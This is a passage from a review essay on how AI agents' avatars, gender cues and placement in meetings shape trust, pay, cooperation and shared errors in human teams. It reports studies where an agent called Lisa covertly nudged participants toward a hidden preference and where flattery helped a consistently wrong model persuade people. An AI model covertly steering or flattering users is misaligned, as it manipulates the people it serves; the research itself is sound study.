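The comparison with human wages is also loose. Tilo compares the result with a global gap of around 18%, and Boran with an Irish gap of 9.6% in 2022. Those figures cover earnings across an economy and partly reflect part-time work, career breaks and the jobs women and men do. The experiment holds the work constant, which is its main strength, but participants divided only a few francs after a session of about 30 minutes in one country. The lower payment did not harm Johanna, because an agent has no living expenses. The concern is that people may get used to treating an avatar unequally and then treat colleagues the same way, which this experiment did not test.

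The payments also don't measure reliance, because someone can accept every suggestion an agent makes and still keep most of the money. So the result gives no reason to expect that a team will check a female avatar's work more carefully than a male one's.

### What people said about their own behaviour

Of the 34 people interviewed, 30 said an agent's gender would not affect how much they trusted it or how much money they gave it. One said that machines have no gender. The researchers call the mismatch between such statements and the payments a "metacognitive blind spot", meaning that people can hold a principle of fairness without noticing when they break it.

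The interviewees were partly right, because the experiment found no significant gender difference in trust. People did pay Johanna less on average, but this could be because nearly everyone paid her a little less or because a minority paid her much less. The lower average therefore doesn't prove that any particular one of the 30 interviewees was wrong about themselves.

People also underestimated the effect of a human appearance. In *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*, Landymore (2026) reports that participants denied that the humanlike agents had swayed them. One participant insisted during the interview that looks shouldn't affect an agent's reward, then realised that they had paid the more humanlike agent more. The students in the Stanford politeness experiment had likewise denied being polite to a computer.

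A manager therefore learns more by comparing how team members behave with different versions of the agent than by asking them whether the avatar's gender matters. Asking reveals little, because most people will sincerely say no.

### Cooperation with gendered AI

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri studied behaviour more directly, using the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In a typical version, each earns €3 if both cooperate and €1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns €5 and the other earns nothing. A player may defect to exploit a partner they expect to cooperate, or out of distrust, because they fear the partner will defect too.

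LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025) reports that more than 400 people played with partners labelled as human or AI and given different genders. Participants exploited AI partners labelled female more and distrusted those labelled male more, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI*. They treated human partners with the same labels similarly. A gendered label was enough to produce these biases, so a team can't avoid the problem just by removing the agent's face if the agent still has a gendered name, such as Johanna.

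This distinction between exploitation and distrust could help explain the Limerick result. To exploit someone, a person first has to expect them to cooperate, so people don't necessarily treat those they trust well. Participants may have found Johanna trustworthy and felt freer to keep the money. This is speculation, since the agents in the virtual office couldn't retaliate and the participants weren't playing a strategic game, but it shows why equal trust scores are poor evidence of equal treatment.

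Gender can also affect how people respond to an agent with authority. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), teams of three worked under a human or AI manager presented as male, female or of unspecified gender. The manager then chose one member for an award. Participants had no strong preference between managers beforehand. Afterwards, winners responded more favourably to male managers, while those who did not win judged female managers more harshly, especially female AI managers.

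According to the title of a follow-up, *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), a visible human likeness also changes these judgements. A team therefore can't assume that people will treat an agent called "Johanna" the same way in a text window as they would if it had a face.

### Studies that found no difference

An experiment in Bamberg with 179 people found no difference between male and female agents. This is evidence against a large, universal bias, but an experiment of this size can easily miss a small one. Even if the participants had been split into just two groups, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

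Faces alone may also give people too little to react to. In an online experiment, 359 men, women and non-binary people rated nine computer-generated faces that looked masculine, feminine or gender-neutral. The faces didn't speak, do any work or turn anyone down, and their gender by itself had no significant effect on the stereotypes people applied or on their social impressions.

In *The A(I) Team*, Mirowska and Arsenyan (2025) separate an agent's gender from how well it conforms to gender stereotypes. For example, a female avatar fits a stereotype when it soothes a worried client, but not when it rejects a budget. They examine how this fit and the agent's human likeness affect people's initial trust and their willingness to work with it. However, participants never interacted with the agents, as NEOMA's *Embedding AI in the workplace* (2026) points out, so their answers are first impressions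 that may not last once they work with one.

Across these few studies, gender seems to matter more when people divide money with an agent, compete with it or receive a disappointing decision from it than when they rate its appearance. The pattern could be a coincidence, because the studies differ in many other ways. Still, it suggests that a pleasant ten-minute demonstration is a poor test for bias. A fair test should include moments when the agent refuses a request, corrects someone or makes a mistake.

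### Race, and likeness to the user

Researchers have studied avatars' race less than their gender, but prejudice can affect how people behave towards virtual figures. In a 2008 experiment by Ron Dotsch and Daniël Wigboldus, Dutch participants walked up to avatars in virtual reality. Participants kept further away from avatars with Moroccan features than from white ones, and the participants' skin showed more signs of stress. The effects were greater among people with stronger implicit prejudice. The avatars weren't AI colleagues, but an AI agent in a virtual meeting room could provoke the same reactions.

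A common proposal is to match the avatar to the user, and experiments with robot co-workers give it some support. People were slower to trust a co-worker whose gender differed from their own, and this mattered more with a robot than with a human. Differences in personality or work style mattered less with a robot. In a 2002 game played for money, Lisa DeBruine found that people also trusted a partner more often when the partner's face had been blended with their own, but they were no less selfish towards that partner.

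Matching the avatar to the user can also backfire. Some employers interview job applicants using an AI that appears as an animated figure with a human voice. Lau and colleagues (2026) studied how this avatar's race and sex affect whether applicants think they were treated fairly. Becker (2026) reports that the applicants mostly trusted the avatars until they received a rejection. Those who then felt most unfairly treated were the ones who matched the avatar in either gender or skin colour, rather than those who differed from it most.

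One possible reason is that people expect more sympathy from someone like themselves, and so take a rejection from them harder. Whatever the cause, an employer that matches avatars to applicants to seem fair could make rejected applicants angrier. A test that ended before the decision would not have shown this effect.

Matching the avatar to the user is also a problem in a team, because an avatar that resembles one member will differ from others. An agent that changes its avatar's race for each viewer would have to guess or store everyone's race. Even if matching did raise trust, nothing in this research suggests that it helps people notice when the agent is wrong, and trust based on a shared skin colour isn't calibrated to the agent's reliability.

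### Familiar and famous faces

An avatar that looks like someone people know takes on that person's reputation. In workshops by Hu and colleagues, managers and workers who imagined AI clones of bosses expected to trust a clone at first because they trusted the person. The clone might deserve that trust on matters of style, such as how the boss phrases an announcement, but not on facts, because the language model doesn't share the boss's record of good judgement.

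People may not notice that an avatar resembles them. Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues showed in 2008 that voters viewed an unfamiliar political candidate more favourably when the researchers had blended the voter's face into the candidate's photograph. A supplier could use the same technique to make an avatar more persuasive without anyone in the team knowing why they liked it.

Using a famous face or voice also raises the question of consent. In May 2024, OpenAI suspended a ChatGPT voice called Sky after Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her. She had earlier turned down a request to voice the product. OpenAI said the voice belonged to another actress and was not intended to imitate Johansson. A company that copies an employee's face could receive the same complaint, and it would have to decide what to do with the avatar when that person resigns, is disgraced or dies.

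The case for giving an ordinary office agent the face of someone colleagues know is weak. They may confuse what the person said with what the agent said, and the agent's errors may damage the person's reputation. A clone makes more sense when the product depends on the person's identity, such as a recorded greeting from the chief executive, provided that the person has agreed and the audience knows it is an AI.

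### The designer's options

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to facilitate its events. The agent will welcome people, introduce speakers, answer questions about the programme and cut off anyone who talks for too long. The designer has to choose a voice for the agent and may add a face. The role requires both warmth and authority, so stereotypes about both women and men could affect how the audience responds.

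**Giving the avatar one gender for everyone** is simple and consistent. Everyone at the event knows which agent a colleague means, and people can learn how reliable it is more easily because they associate its successes and errors with one figure. But any bias towards that identity affects every interaction. A female default has some commercial appeal, since *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* cites research in which people saw female AI as warmer and were more satisfied with female service robots. However, Boran cites the warning in a 2019 UNESCO report, *I'd Blush If I Could*, that assistants with female voices present women as obliging helpers who are always available. A male default avoids that association, but a male voice that silences speakers carries a different stereotype.

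**The user's choice.** Letting each person choose the avatar's identity respects their preferences and spares the company from picking a default. In 2021, Apple stopped giving English-speaking users a female Siri voice by default and asked them to select one. User choice works best when one person uses the agent alone, because the whole audience at an event has to hear the same voice. People may also choose the voice that fits their stereotypes, and the company would be unable to assign voices at random, which it needs to do to compare them fairly.

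**Several identities.** The company could choose the facilitator's voice and face at random for each event. No group would then always appear as the helper or the enforcer, and the organisers could compare how audiences treat each version. However, regular participants may think they are dealing with different agents. If "Johan" gave them a wrong room number last month, they may not realise that "Johanna" runs on the same model and is just as likely to make that mistake, so the organisers would need to tell them clearly. If several agents share the work, the organisers should also assign identities to jobs at random, so that the note-taker isn't always a woman and the analyst always a man.

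**No apparent gender.** A designer can avoid explicitly choosing a gender by giving the avatar an ambiguous voice or face. In 2019 a Danish group released one such voice, Q, with a pitch between those of typical male and female voices. The main objection is that people may assign a gender anyway. Bazazi and colleagues note that users often do this with systems such as ChatGPT, which have no explicit gender cues. Designers therefore need to find out what users perceive, and *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* (Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues, 2026) offers guidelines for measuring this. A simple start is to let listeners describe the voice in their own words before they see any list of genders, because a forced choice between "male" and "female" would make them pick one even if they had perceived neither.

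A **plainly non-human avatar**, such as a stylised robot, an animated shape or a text display, gives people no skin colour to react to and fewer signs of gender. *Pitfalls of Embodiment in Human-Agent Experiment Design* argues that a body can bring stereotypes about race and gender to people's attention, whereas theories of online communication suggest that hiding appearances can help a team. However, people may like a non-human agent less. In the Limerick experiment, the desk robot received less trust, credit and money than the humanlike agents. Lower trust is a problem if it stops people from using the agent, but it does no harm if the agent is equally capable and people still accept its good advice. A non-human agent can also still have a gendered voice or name, so the designer has to consider those separately.

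For the event facilitator, a plainly artificial figure with a gender-neutral name would be a sensible default. It can greet people warmly through its wording, show the programme on screen, and use a coloured light to signal that a speaker's time is up. If the organisers want speech, they can rotate several voices and keep the script the same. A human identity would be easier to justify for an agent that plays a character, such as a difficult customer in a training exercise, because the character's identity is part of the task.

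Rotating voices would also let the company look for bias, but one event won't provide much evidence. The organisers could record how often speakers stop when the facilitator asks them to. If speakers complied 60% of the time with one voice and 50% with another, the company would need nearly 400 separate requests with each voice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the same speakers appeared repeatedly. A large supplier can collect that many across its customers, but a team of ten can't. If the team sees no difference between a male and a female avatar in its first few meetings, it has learned almost nothing about whether it treats them equally.

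## What changes when the agent joins a team

When an AI agent joins a team, people respond to each other as well as to the agent. They see how their colleagues treat it, split their attention between it and each other, and decide which work to leave to it. In the experiments so far, the agent's usefulness and its place in the conversation affected teams more clearly than how human it looked or sounded. The one experiment that compared an avatar with other bodies had too few teams to show whether the avatar helped.

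### What a team adds to a conversation

Two people can take turns speaking, but in a meeting of five, people use glances and half-raised hands to settle who speaks next. An agent that misses these signals may interrupt or wait too long. Cominelli, Galatolo and colleagues (2026), in *Teaming Up with Artificial Agents in Non-routine Analytical Tasks*, note that robots still struggle to recognise whose turn it is and whom a speaker is addressing. They cite search-and-rescue simulations in which an AI teammate couldn't process nonverbal signals, which led to miscommunication and poor coordination.

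An automated teammate can reduce people's performance when it does much the same job as they do, but people tend to increase their effort when it does a different job, according to economic studies that Cominelli and colleagues review. A team may therefore get more from an agent that drafts reports for an analyst to check than from one that drafts alongside the analyst.

Team members also use the agent in front of colleagues. An analyst who argues with it in a meeting may seem rude, or foolish for arguing with software, which isn't a concern in private. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) argues that an avatar adds a visible "someone" to a group, which makes people more aware of social norms and of their own behaviour. This can strengthen engagement, but people may also defer to the agent or worry more about the impression they make.

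*Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) cites earlier findings that groups gave higher trust ratings to facilitating agents with a body than to those without one, and shared speaking turns more evenly with them. But it also cites findings that a very prominent agent that acted on its own could suppress people's critical thinking and make them feel less needed.

### The escape room in Pisa

Cominelli and colleagues directly tested how an agent's body affects teams. Between April and June 2024, 174 students at the University of Pisa, split into 77 teams, had 25 minutes to get out of an escape room. Twenty teams had three people. In the others, two people worked with an agent that ran on GPT-4 and took the form of a plain computer box, an avatar on a screen, or Abel, a hyper-realistic humanoid robot.

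All three agents had the same voice, the same instructions to be kind and cooperative, and no internet access. Their answers also appeared as text on a shared screen. The avatar looked very similar to Abel. Neither made gestures or facial expressions, so the results may not apply to an avatar that smiles and nods.

Each team had to solve four puzzles in order. They had to find the odd one out among seven scrambled words, solve number puzzles, identify a city from history and geography, and crack a code by trial and error, as in the board game Mastermind.

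| | Three people | Two people and the box | Two people and the avatar | Two people and Abel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 16 | 23 | 18 |
| Escaped | 85% | 69% | 57% | 78% |
| Average time in minutes | 20.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 17.2 |
| Errors per completed puzzle | 7.30 | 4.68 | 4.33 | 2.44 |
| Total errors per team | 19.8 | 16.1 | 22.1 | 8.9 |

All-human teams escaped most often and avatar teams least often, but three more escapes would have raised the avatar teams' rate from 57% to 70%, about the same as with the box. Even the widest gap, between all-human and avatar teams, gives a p-value of about 0.05 in an exact test, before correcting for the six possible comparisons between conditions. Cominelli and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and warn that the study was too small to detect gaps of this size reliably.

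Results varied more among teams with an agent than among all-human teams. Some teams with an agent escaped very quickly, and others were still stuck when the time ran out. Among the teams that escaped, those with an agent took 16 minutes 20 seconds on average, compared with 19 minutes 21 seconds for all-human teams, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The wider spread is visible in the graphs of finishing times, but statistical tests didn't confirm it and found no difference in the distribution of total times across all teams. If the wider spread is real, it matters to a manager with only one team, who can't offset a bad result with good ones elsewhere.

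Agents helped most clearly on the first puzzle, which involved unscrambling words and finding the odd one out, a task well suited to language models. Teams with an agent took 4 minutes 9 seconds on average, compared with 6 minutes 40 seconds for all-human teams, and the difference remained significant after correction. All-human teams were faster on the number puzzles, at 2 minutes 51 seconds compared with 4 minutes 28 seconds, but that difference was not significant after correction. A team that judged its agent by the first puzzle alone would have expected too much of it on the number puzzles.

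Teams with an agent averaged 3.78 errors per completed puzzle, about half the 7.30 of all-human teams (p = 0.05). The paper's text gives 5.78, but its table gives 3.78, which fits the reported difference of 3.52. However, avatar teams made more errors in total than all-human teams, and over twice as many as Abel's teams. The averages per puzzle leave out two avatar teams and two box teams, probably because they didn't complete any puzzles, and this may make both agents look better than they were.

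Cominelli and colleagues suggest that wrong guesses helped the all-human teams explore, and that the agents may have made the other teams search more cautiously. This explanation is plausible for the code puzzle, where every wrong guess provides information. It applies less well to office work where a wrong guess reaches a client.

The researchers suggest that an uncanny valley effect may explain the avatar's results. Physical presence is at least as good an explanation, because the avatar and Abel looked very similar but only Abel was in the room. Students' answers about how human the agent seemed also did not differ significantly across conditions. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) offers some support for the role of physical presence. People who worked with robots in a real room based their trust partly on the robots'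 presence, and one said that "they're in the room, physically". People who did the task in a virtual world based their trust on how reliably the robots performed.

The experiment also can't show whether adding an agent to a team of two people helps, because it had no two-person teams without an agent. It compared the agent with a third person, who could look around the room and think aloud without waiting for a question. Most office teams would add an agent to the people they already have, and the all-human escape rate is little help in making that choice.

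The students also sent fewer but longer messages to the agents with bodies. On average, each student sent the box 3.3 messages of 10.5 words, the avatar 3.1 messages of 13.5 words, and Abel 2.3 messages of 18.7 words. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 35, 42 and 43 words per person, so students said slightly more in total to the avatar and Abel. People in all-human teams exchanged 7.6 messages each, but they were talking among themselves rather than questioning an agent.

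Students called the robot Abel by name, used more complex sentences with it and asked it fewer questions. Cominelli and colleagues interpret this as a sign that students treated Abel less as a tool and more as a teammate. Other details fit that interpretation less well. Students gave more orders to Abel and the avatar than to the box, and one told the robot, "Abel please shut up". They said "we" more often to the box than to the avatar, as in "What number can we say to solve this riddle?", which sounds at least as much like teamwork. The differences that remained significant after statistical correction all involved Abel, so the study gives little evidence that people speak differently to an avatar than to a box.

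### The agent's place in the conversation

*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent's appearance the same and changed its place in a video call. The agent, Lisa, was a cartoon figure with a voice and ran on GPT-4o. Eighteen pairs of friends, colleagues or partners played consultants to a fictional high school. Each pair held three discussions of 12 to 15 minutes to invent signature pizzas for the school, plan a course on global citizenship, and set priorities for a school on Mars.

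In each pair, one person received a strong preference to start from and the other a flexible one. Lisa also had a preference, which the pair didn't know about, and subtly nudged them towards it. Every pair tried three arrangements:

- **Roundtable:** Lisa sat at the virtual table, as large as the people. It could raise a hand, or speak after three seconds of silence.
- **Peripheral:** Lisa appeared smaller, outside the table. It could raise a hand but not speak until someone clicked to invite it in, and either person could send it out again.
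- **Breakout:** Lisa was absent from the shared call. Each person could visit it in a private room, where it couldn't hear the main discussion.

At the table, people followed ordinary meeting norms. They often ignored Lisa's raised hand until they had finished a thought, but then usually invited the agent to speak. They also turned to it during lulls, or for a check when they already agreed. Each invitation gave it another chance to promote its preference, so an agent can gain influence just by being present when the conversation pauses.

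Participants said they held back partly because other people were present. One said they were more polite to Lisa than they would have been in private because "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans". People in the Swiss virtual office had greeted Johan and Johanna when no one else was watching, so colleagues' presence isn't necessary for courtesy but seems to strengthen it.

The remark in the paper's title expresses guilt about having ignored Lisa. It shows that a person can feel bad about leaving an agent out, but Johnson and colleagues didn't measure guilt in their questionnaires, so their study doesn't establish how common this is. It is still worth asking about guilt in a pilot, because people who feel obliged to include an agent may spend too much time on its suggestions.

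In the peripheral arrangement, people could remove Lisa with one click, but they rarely did. Most noticed its raised hand, grew curious and invited it in earlier than they had planned. Most pairs then kept it at the table for the rest of the discussion. Anyone who sent it out could also have to explain why. One participant asked, "Why'd you kick her out?", and people sometimes gave way to avoid friction. A mute button may therefore do little if using it looks like overruling a colleague.

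Private rooms removed the social pressure, and pairs used Lisa more as a tool, agreeing on questions beforehand and dividing them up. But some people also used it against their partners. In one pair, one person asked Lisa how to win their partner over, while the partner wanted an argument that would "destroy their reasoning".

Lisa's influence was also harder to notice in private, because Lisa praised people's ideas and attached its own theme to them. One pair had agreed that their course should offer cultural experiences, and one member suggested a Japanese tea ceremony to Lisa. The pair came back from their private rooms talking about trade and resources, and those topics shaped the rest of their discussion.

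The shared arrangements made it easier to challenge Lisa openly. The person with the stronger preference usually disagreed first, and the other often joined in. Lisa tended to side with whoever had the stronger view, because that view dominated the conversation it was responding to. Some of the people it supported then tried to keep the discussion fair by softening their position, so that their partner wouldn't feel outnumbered. These pairs knew each other well, but colleagues competing for a budget might welcome the support instead.

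In the questionnaires, people with strong preferences reported watching for Lisa's errors more in the peripheral arrangement than in private rooms. They also reported slacking off least at the round table, although that result is at the edge of statistical significance. People with flexible preferences found the round table more mentally demanding than the peripheral arrangement. Ratings of Lisa's influence on the final decision didn't differ detectably between arrangements, so researchers using only these ratings would have missed the different ways it gained influence.

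The arrangements changed both Lisa's visibility and people's control over it, so the study can't separate the two effects. It also had no discussions without an agent. It does show that a team can change how it interacts with an agent by moving the agent on the screen, without changing its face.

### How team members talk about the agent

Calling an agent "she" is weak evidence of trust. In a simulated aircraft reconnaissance task, 44 people worked in pairs with a synthetic pilot. Researchers counted remarks that treated the pilot as a person or as an object, then compared the counts with questionnaires and team performance.

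Personifying remarks did not correlate with trust in the pilot or with how human it seemed to people. But people who made more objectifying remarks considered the pilot less trustworthy and less human. Neither kind of remark was related to how well the team performed.

The researchers suggest that people personify machines because it makes communication easier. Saying "ask her" is simpler than avoiding the pronoun. If a colleague starts calling Johanna "that thing", this may be a better sign of changing trust than another colleague's long-standing use of "she".

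Over time, the two people in a pair became more alike in how often they personified the pilot and how much they trusted it. They may have influenced each other, or both may have been reacting to the same performance. Either way, a manager should not count two colleagues' trust in an agent as two independent judgements.

### When the agent is wrong

An agent will sometimes give its team bad advice, and a human voice or manner might make people slower to notice. Westby, Radke and colleagues tested this in *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, with 69 people in 20 teams of three or four. Each team had 40 minutes to solve a puzzle on a video call. An agent called the Puzzle Master, which appeared only as a black screen, gave six clues at fixed times. The clues were either true or false, and the voice was either a recording of an actress or clearly robotic.

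Trust was 15.6 points higher, on a scale from 6 to 30, when the agent gave true clues than when it gave false ones. Part of that difference comes from the questionnaire itself, because several of its six questions asked whether the clues had been helpful or informative. The human voice had no detectable effect on trust, even when the agent misled its team.

After 30 minutes, teams with true clues had passed 1.4 more of the puzzle's seven milestones than teams with false ones. By the end, the gap was 1.2 and no longer statistically significant. Westby and colleagues report that several teams with false clues sped up once they realised the agent was unhelpful. But because the gap hardly shrank and there were only five teams for each combination of voice and clues, the study can't show that teams generally recovered.

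Some teams discovered that a clue from the agent was bad because it contradicted a part of the puzzle they had already solved. Others found out after repeatedly trying to apply a clue that didn't work. An office team may get neither kind of warning about a long-range forecast that nobody has estimated independently.

The agent with a robotic voice seemed more human when its clues were true, whereas the agent with the actress's voice seemed more human when its clues were false. The researchers suggest that people expected a humanlike partner to struggle with a hard puzzle as they did. If so, mistakes may make a humanlike avatar seem more like a colleague, even as people trust it less.

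Bailey (2025), in *Human or Machine?*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Glasgow, tested humanlike writing in an AI teammate without an avatar. Forty-four people each led a team with one human and one AI teammate, though both were scripted. They had 90 seconds to identify the location in each of 30 Google Earth images, and then saw the correct answer. The human teammate was right 30% of the time. The AI was right either 90% or 60% of the time, and it either stated its answer plainly or introduced itself as "Pixie" and wrote warmly.

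After each image, people rated which teammate had influenced them more, from 0 for the human to 100 for the AI.

| | Plain AI | Warm AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's influence when right 90% of the time | 76.8 | 68.8 |
| AI's influence when right 60% of the time | 61.5 | 65.2 |
| Team leader's correct answers with the 90% AI | 73% | 69% |
| Team leader's correct answers with the 60% AI | 46% | 54% |

The plain AI's influence was 15.3 points lower when it was less reliable, but the warm AI's was only 3.6 points lower. A warm manner may therefore make people less sensitive to an agent's reliability, and their trust less well calibrated. The evidence is thin, with 11 people in each group and a p-value of 0.042 for the interaction. Warm and plain versions with the same reliability did not differ significantly in influence.

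Bailey warns that warmth could lead people to trust an unreliable AI too much, but the experiment doesn't show over-reliance, because people in all four groups would have got more answers right by copying the AI every time. With the less reliable AI, the warm version's extra influence may have helped, since the human teammate was less reliable still. In a team with more knowledgeable colleagues, the same influence could do harm.

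People's ratings of their teammates also had little relation to accuracy. The human teammate was right 30% of the time and received average scores of 71 to 77 out of 100, while the AI that was right twice as often received 75 to 77. When a team rates its agent against human colleagues, the scores may therefore reflect politeness more than accuracy.

In a later experiment, Bailey found that an AI could gain trust by adapting its behaviour to people's social expectations. Misjudging those expectations had a stronger effect, reducing both trust and performance. An avatar that jokes while a colleague is explaining a missed deadline may therefore lose more trust than it would gain from a well-timed joke.

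### What to observe in a pilot

In a real team, some of an agent's effects may appear outside the conversations that include it. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes workers whose shared chat included an AI agent. The agent could be useful, for example by finding information buried in a long thread. But some members created private chats without it to discuss sensitive matters such as hiring or to preserve a sense of autonomy. One suspected that the team was using the shared chat less. Someone who counted only questions to the agent could miss these effects and conclude that the pilot had succeeded.

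A pilot should start with a few weeks without the agent, to measure how much colleagues normally talk to each other. The team can then count messages between people in shared channels, without reading them, and ask anonymously whether anyone has moved conversations elsewhere. If the agent joins first as a voice or text window and gets an avatar later, the team can also see whether a change began with the agent or with the avatar. If several teams take part, some should start with the avatar and lose it later, so that the effect of growing familiarity isn't mistaken for an effect of the avatar.

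An observer can learn more from watching a few meetings than from a satisfaction survey. With everyone's consent, they can note who addresses the agent and whether a colleague in the room could have answered the question. They should also note whether people turn to the avatar whenever the conversation stops, because it may then be influencing decisions without adding anything useful. They should compare how long each person speaks before and after the agent arrives, since an agent that repeats the dominant view can lead a quieter colleague to speak less.

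Observers can also record whether anyone contradicts the agent aloud, and whether others join in. If nobody does, the agent may have been right, so the observer needs to check its claims afterwards. If nobody ever mutes the agent, they may not have wanted to, so the observer can ask team members privately whether they did, and whether they would have felt guilty or worried about what their colleagues would think.

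The team can experiment with where the agent communicates as well as how it looks. For example, an avatar might read overdue tasks aloud in a meeting one week and send each person a private reminder the next. *Can You Say This for Me?* cites evidence that private prompts from an agent work better and that people prefer them. But private conversations hide the agent's influence from the rest of the team, so people should tell their colleagues when an argument came from the agent.

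The team should separate its results by kind of work, since the agents in Pisa helped with words but perhaps not with numbers. For each kind, it can record how long the work took, how many errors colleagues caught, and how long people were stuck before asking someone else for help. If several teams take part, the manager should look at each team's results separately, because a good average could include a team that the agent is holding back.

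## How an agent's errors and biases spread through a team

Colleagues can catch each other's mistakes mainly because they make different ones. If they all take advice from the same agent, they tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote or a second opinion is unlikely to catch. In experiments with text-based AI, groups relied on the AI's recommendations more than individuals did, and people gave up correct answers more readily when several AI advisers agreed. None of the studies cited here tested whether a realistic avatar leads a team to adopt more of an agent's errors.

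### Three people who vote

The usual argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, which Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, apply to panels of AI systems. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For three voters who are each right with probability p,

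chance of a correct majority = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Here p³ is the chance that all three are right, and 3p²(1 − p) is the chance that exactly two are.

In the invented example with 100 recommendations, the agent was right 80 times. People with the chat window accepted 80% of its right recommendations and 30% of its wrong ones, while people with the avatar accepted 92.5% and 70%. If three colleagues see the same recommendation, judge it without consulting each other, and then vote, their chance of being right depends on whether the agent was right, so the formula has to be applied once for right recommendations and once for wrong ones.

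| | Chat window | Avatar |
|---|---|---|
| One person is right when the agent is right | 80% | 92.5% |
| The majority is right when the agent is right | 89.6% | 98.4% |
| One person is right when the agent is wrong | 70% | 30% |
| The majority is right when the agent is wrong | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| One person is right, overall | 78% | 80% |
| The majority is right, overall | 87.4% | 83.0% |

The overall figure for the chat window is 0.8 × 89.6% + 0.2 × 78.4%, or 87.4%. Although each person alone does slightly better with the avatar, three people who vote do worse with it.

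If the avatar users' errors were independent, a majority vote among three of them, each right 80% of the time, would be right 89.6% of the time. Sharing the agent's advice lowers the vote's accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. It lowers the accuracy of the chat-window users' vote very little, because they do nearly as well when the agent is wrong as when it is right.

Adding people widens the gap between the chat window and the avatar. A vote helps only on questions that most people would get right alone, so the critical over-reliance rate for a vote is 50%. With the avatar, most people accept the agent's wrong advice. A team of five would be right 92.1% of the time with the chat window and 83.0% with the avatar. As more people join, the chat-window team's accuracy approaches 100%, while the avatar team's falls towards 80%, the agent's own accuracy.

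The avatar also makes agreement a weaker sign that the team is right. All three people give the same answer 71% of the time with the avatar and 49% of the time with the chat window. But 9.7% of the unanimous answers are wrong with the avatar, compared with 2.4% with the chat window. A manager who takes unanimity as a sign of safety would therefore be wrongly reassured more often with the avatar.

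If the agent is right only 60% of the time and people keep the same habits, the team is right 85.1% of the time with the chat window and 67.7% with the avatar. A team that votes does better with the avatar only when the agent is right more than about 87% of the time. For one person deciding alone, the threshold is about 76%.

These numbers are invented, so they illustrate what would happen if an avatar raised acceptance this much but aren't evidence that it does. They are also based on the assumptions that all the questions are equally hard and that colleagues judge independently once the agent has advised them, although real colleagues usually talk before they decide.

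### When colleagues discuss the advice

When team members discuss an agent's advice, they might notice its errors, or they might persuade people to accept errors they would have rejected alone. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals in an online experiment with 326 people. Participants read eight facts about a criminal defendant, such as age and previous offences, and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. They also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several American states have used. Some people decided alone, and others had to reach a consensus in a text chatroom.

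Groups followed the algorithm more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but groups and individuals did not differ significantly in final accuracy. Judging by the chat logs, the algorithm gained its influence because people used its prediction as a starting point for their own first opinion and sometimes let it break the tie when they disagreed. An agent that breaks ties in effect has an extra vote, so the three-person calculation may understate its influence in a real meeting.

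Discussion also had some benefits. Groups were more confident than individuals when overturning a wrong prediction. Groups whose members had more varied thinking styles relied less on the algorithm but were no more accurate. The experiment did not use avatars.

People can also make the same errors as an AI without being influenced by it, because some cases mislead both. Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. But when the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person also chose the wrong answer 53% of the time.

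When a manager finds the agent's mistake in two analysts' work, the analysts may have copied it or made the same mistake on their own. The manager needs to see how colleagues without the agent handled the same case before concluding that the analysts copied it.

An agent can also reduce shared errors if it helps colleagues use what they already know. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 138 groups of three chose between job candidates in a text chat. Each member had some information that the others lacked, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. In some groups, a language model that did not know which candidate was best summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued against the emerging view.

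With the model, 56.5% of the groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The facilitated groups also sent more messages that signalled agreement, so more agreement went along with better decisions here. This result probably differs from that of Chiang's experiment because the model drew out information from several people, whereas COMPAS gave everyone the same answer. A team's risk of shared error may therefore depend less on how much an agent takes part in the discussion than on whether it supplies the conclusion.

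Shared errors may also persist. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people discussed five reasoning questions, one after another, with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time. Without this feedback, the model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right 38%. In the same study, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion.

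People apparently learned little about whether the model was reliable from their one-to-one text conversations with it. The conversations covered science, logic and probability, and few people knew the answers beforehand, so experts at work might judge its reliability better. But until an office team learns how a forecast turned out, every member may be relying on the same unreliable model.

### Why agreement persuades

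Suppose an analyst asks three colleagues which supplier to choose, and all three name the same one. If each of them repeated the answer the team's agent gave them, the analyst has heard only the agent's opinion. Experiments with panels of AI advisers show that such agreement can strongly affect people, although the agreement was among machines rather than colleagues.

For *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 Japanese crowd workers make 50 predictions each about a person's income, a defendant's chance of reoffending or the outcome of a speed date. Participants answered first, then read advice from one, three or five AIs and answered again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and a language model wrote its explanations.

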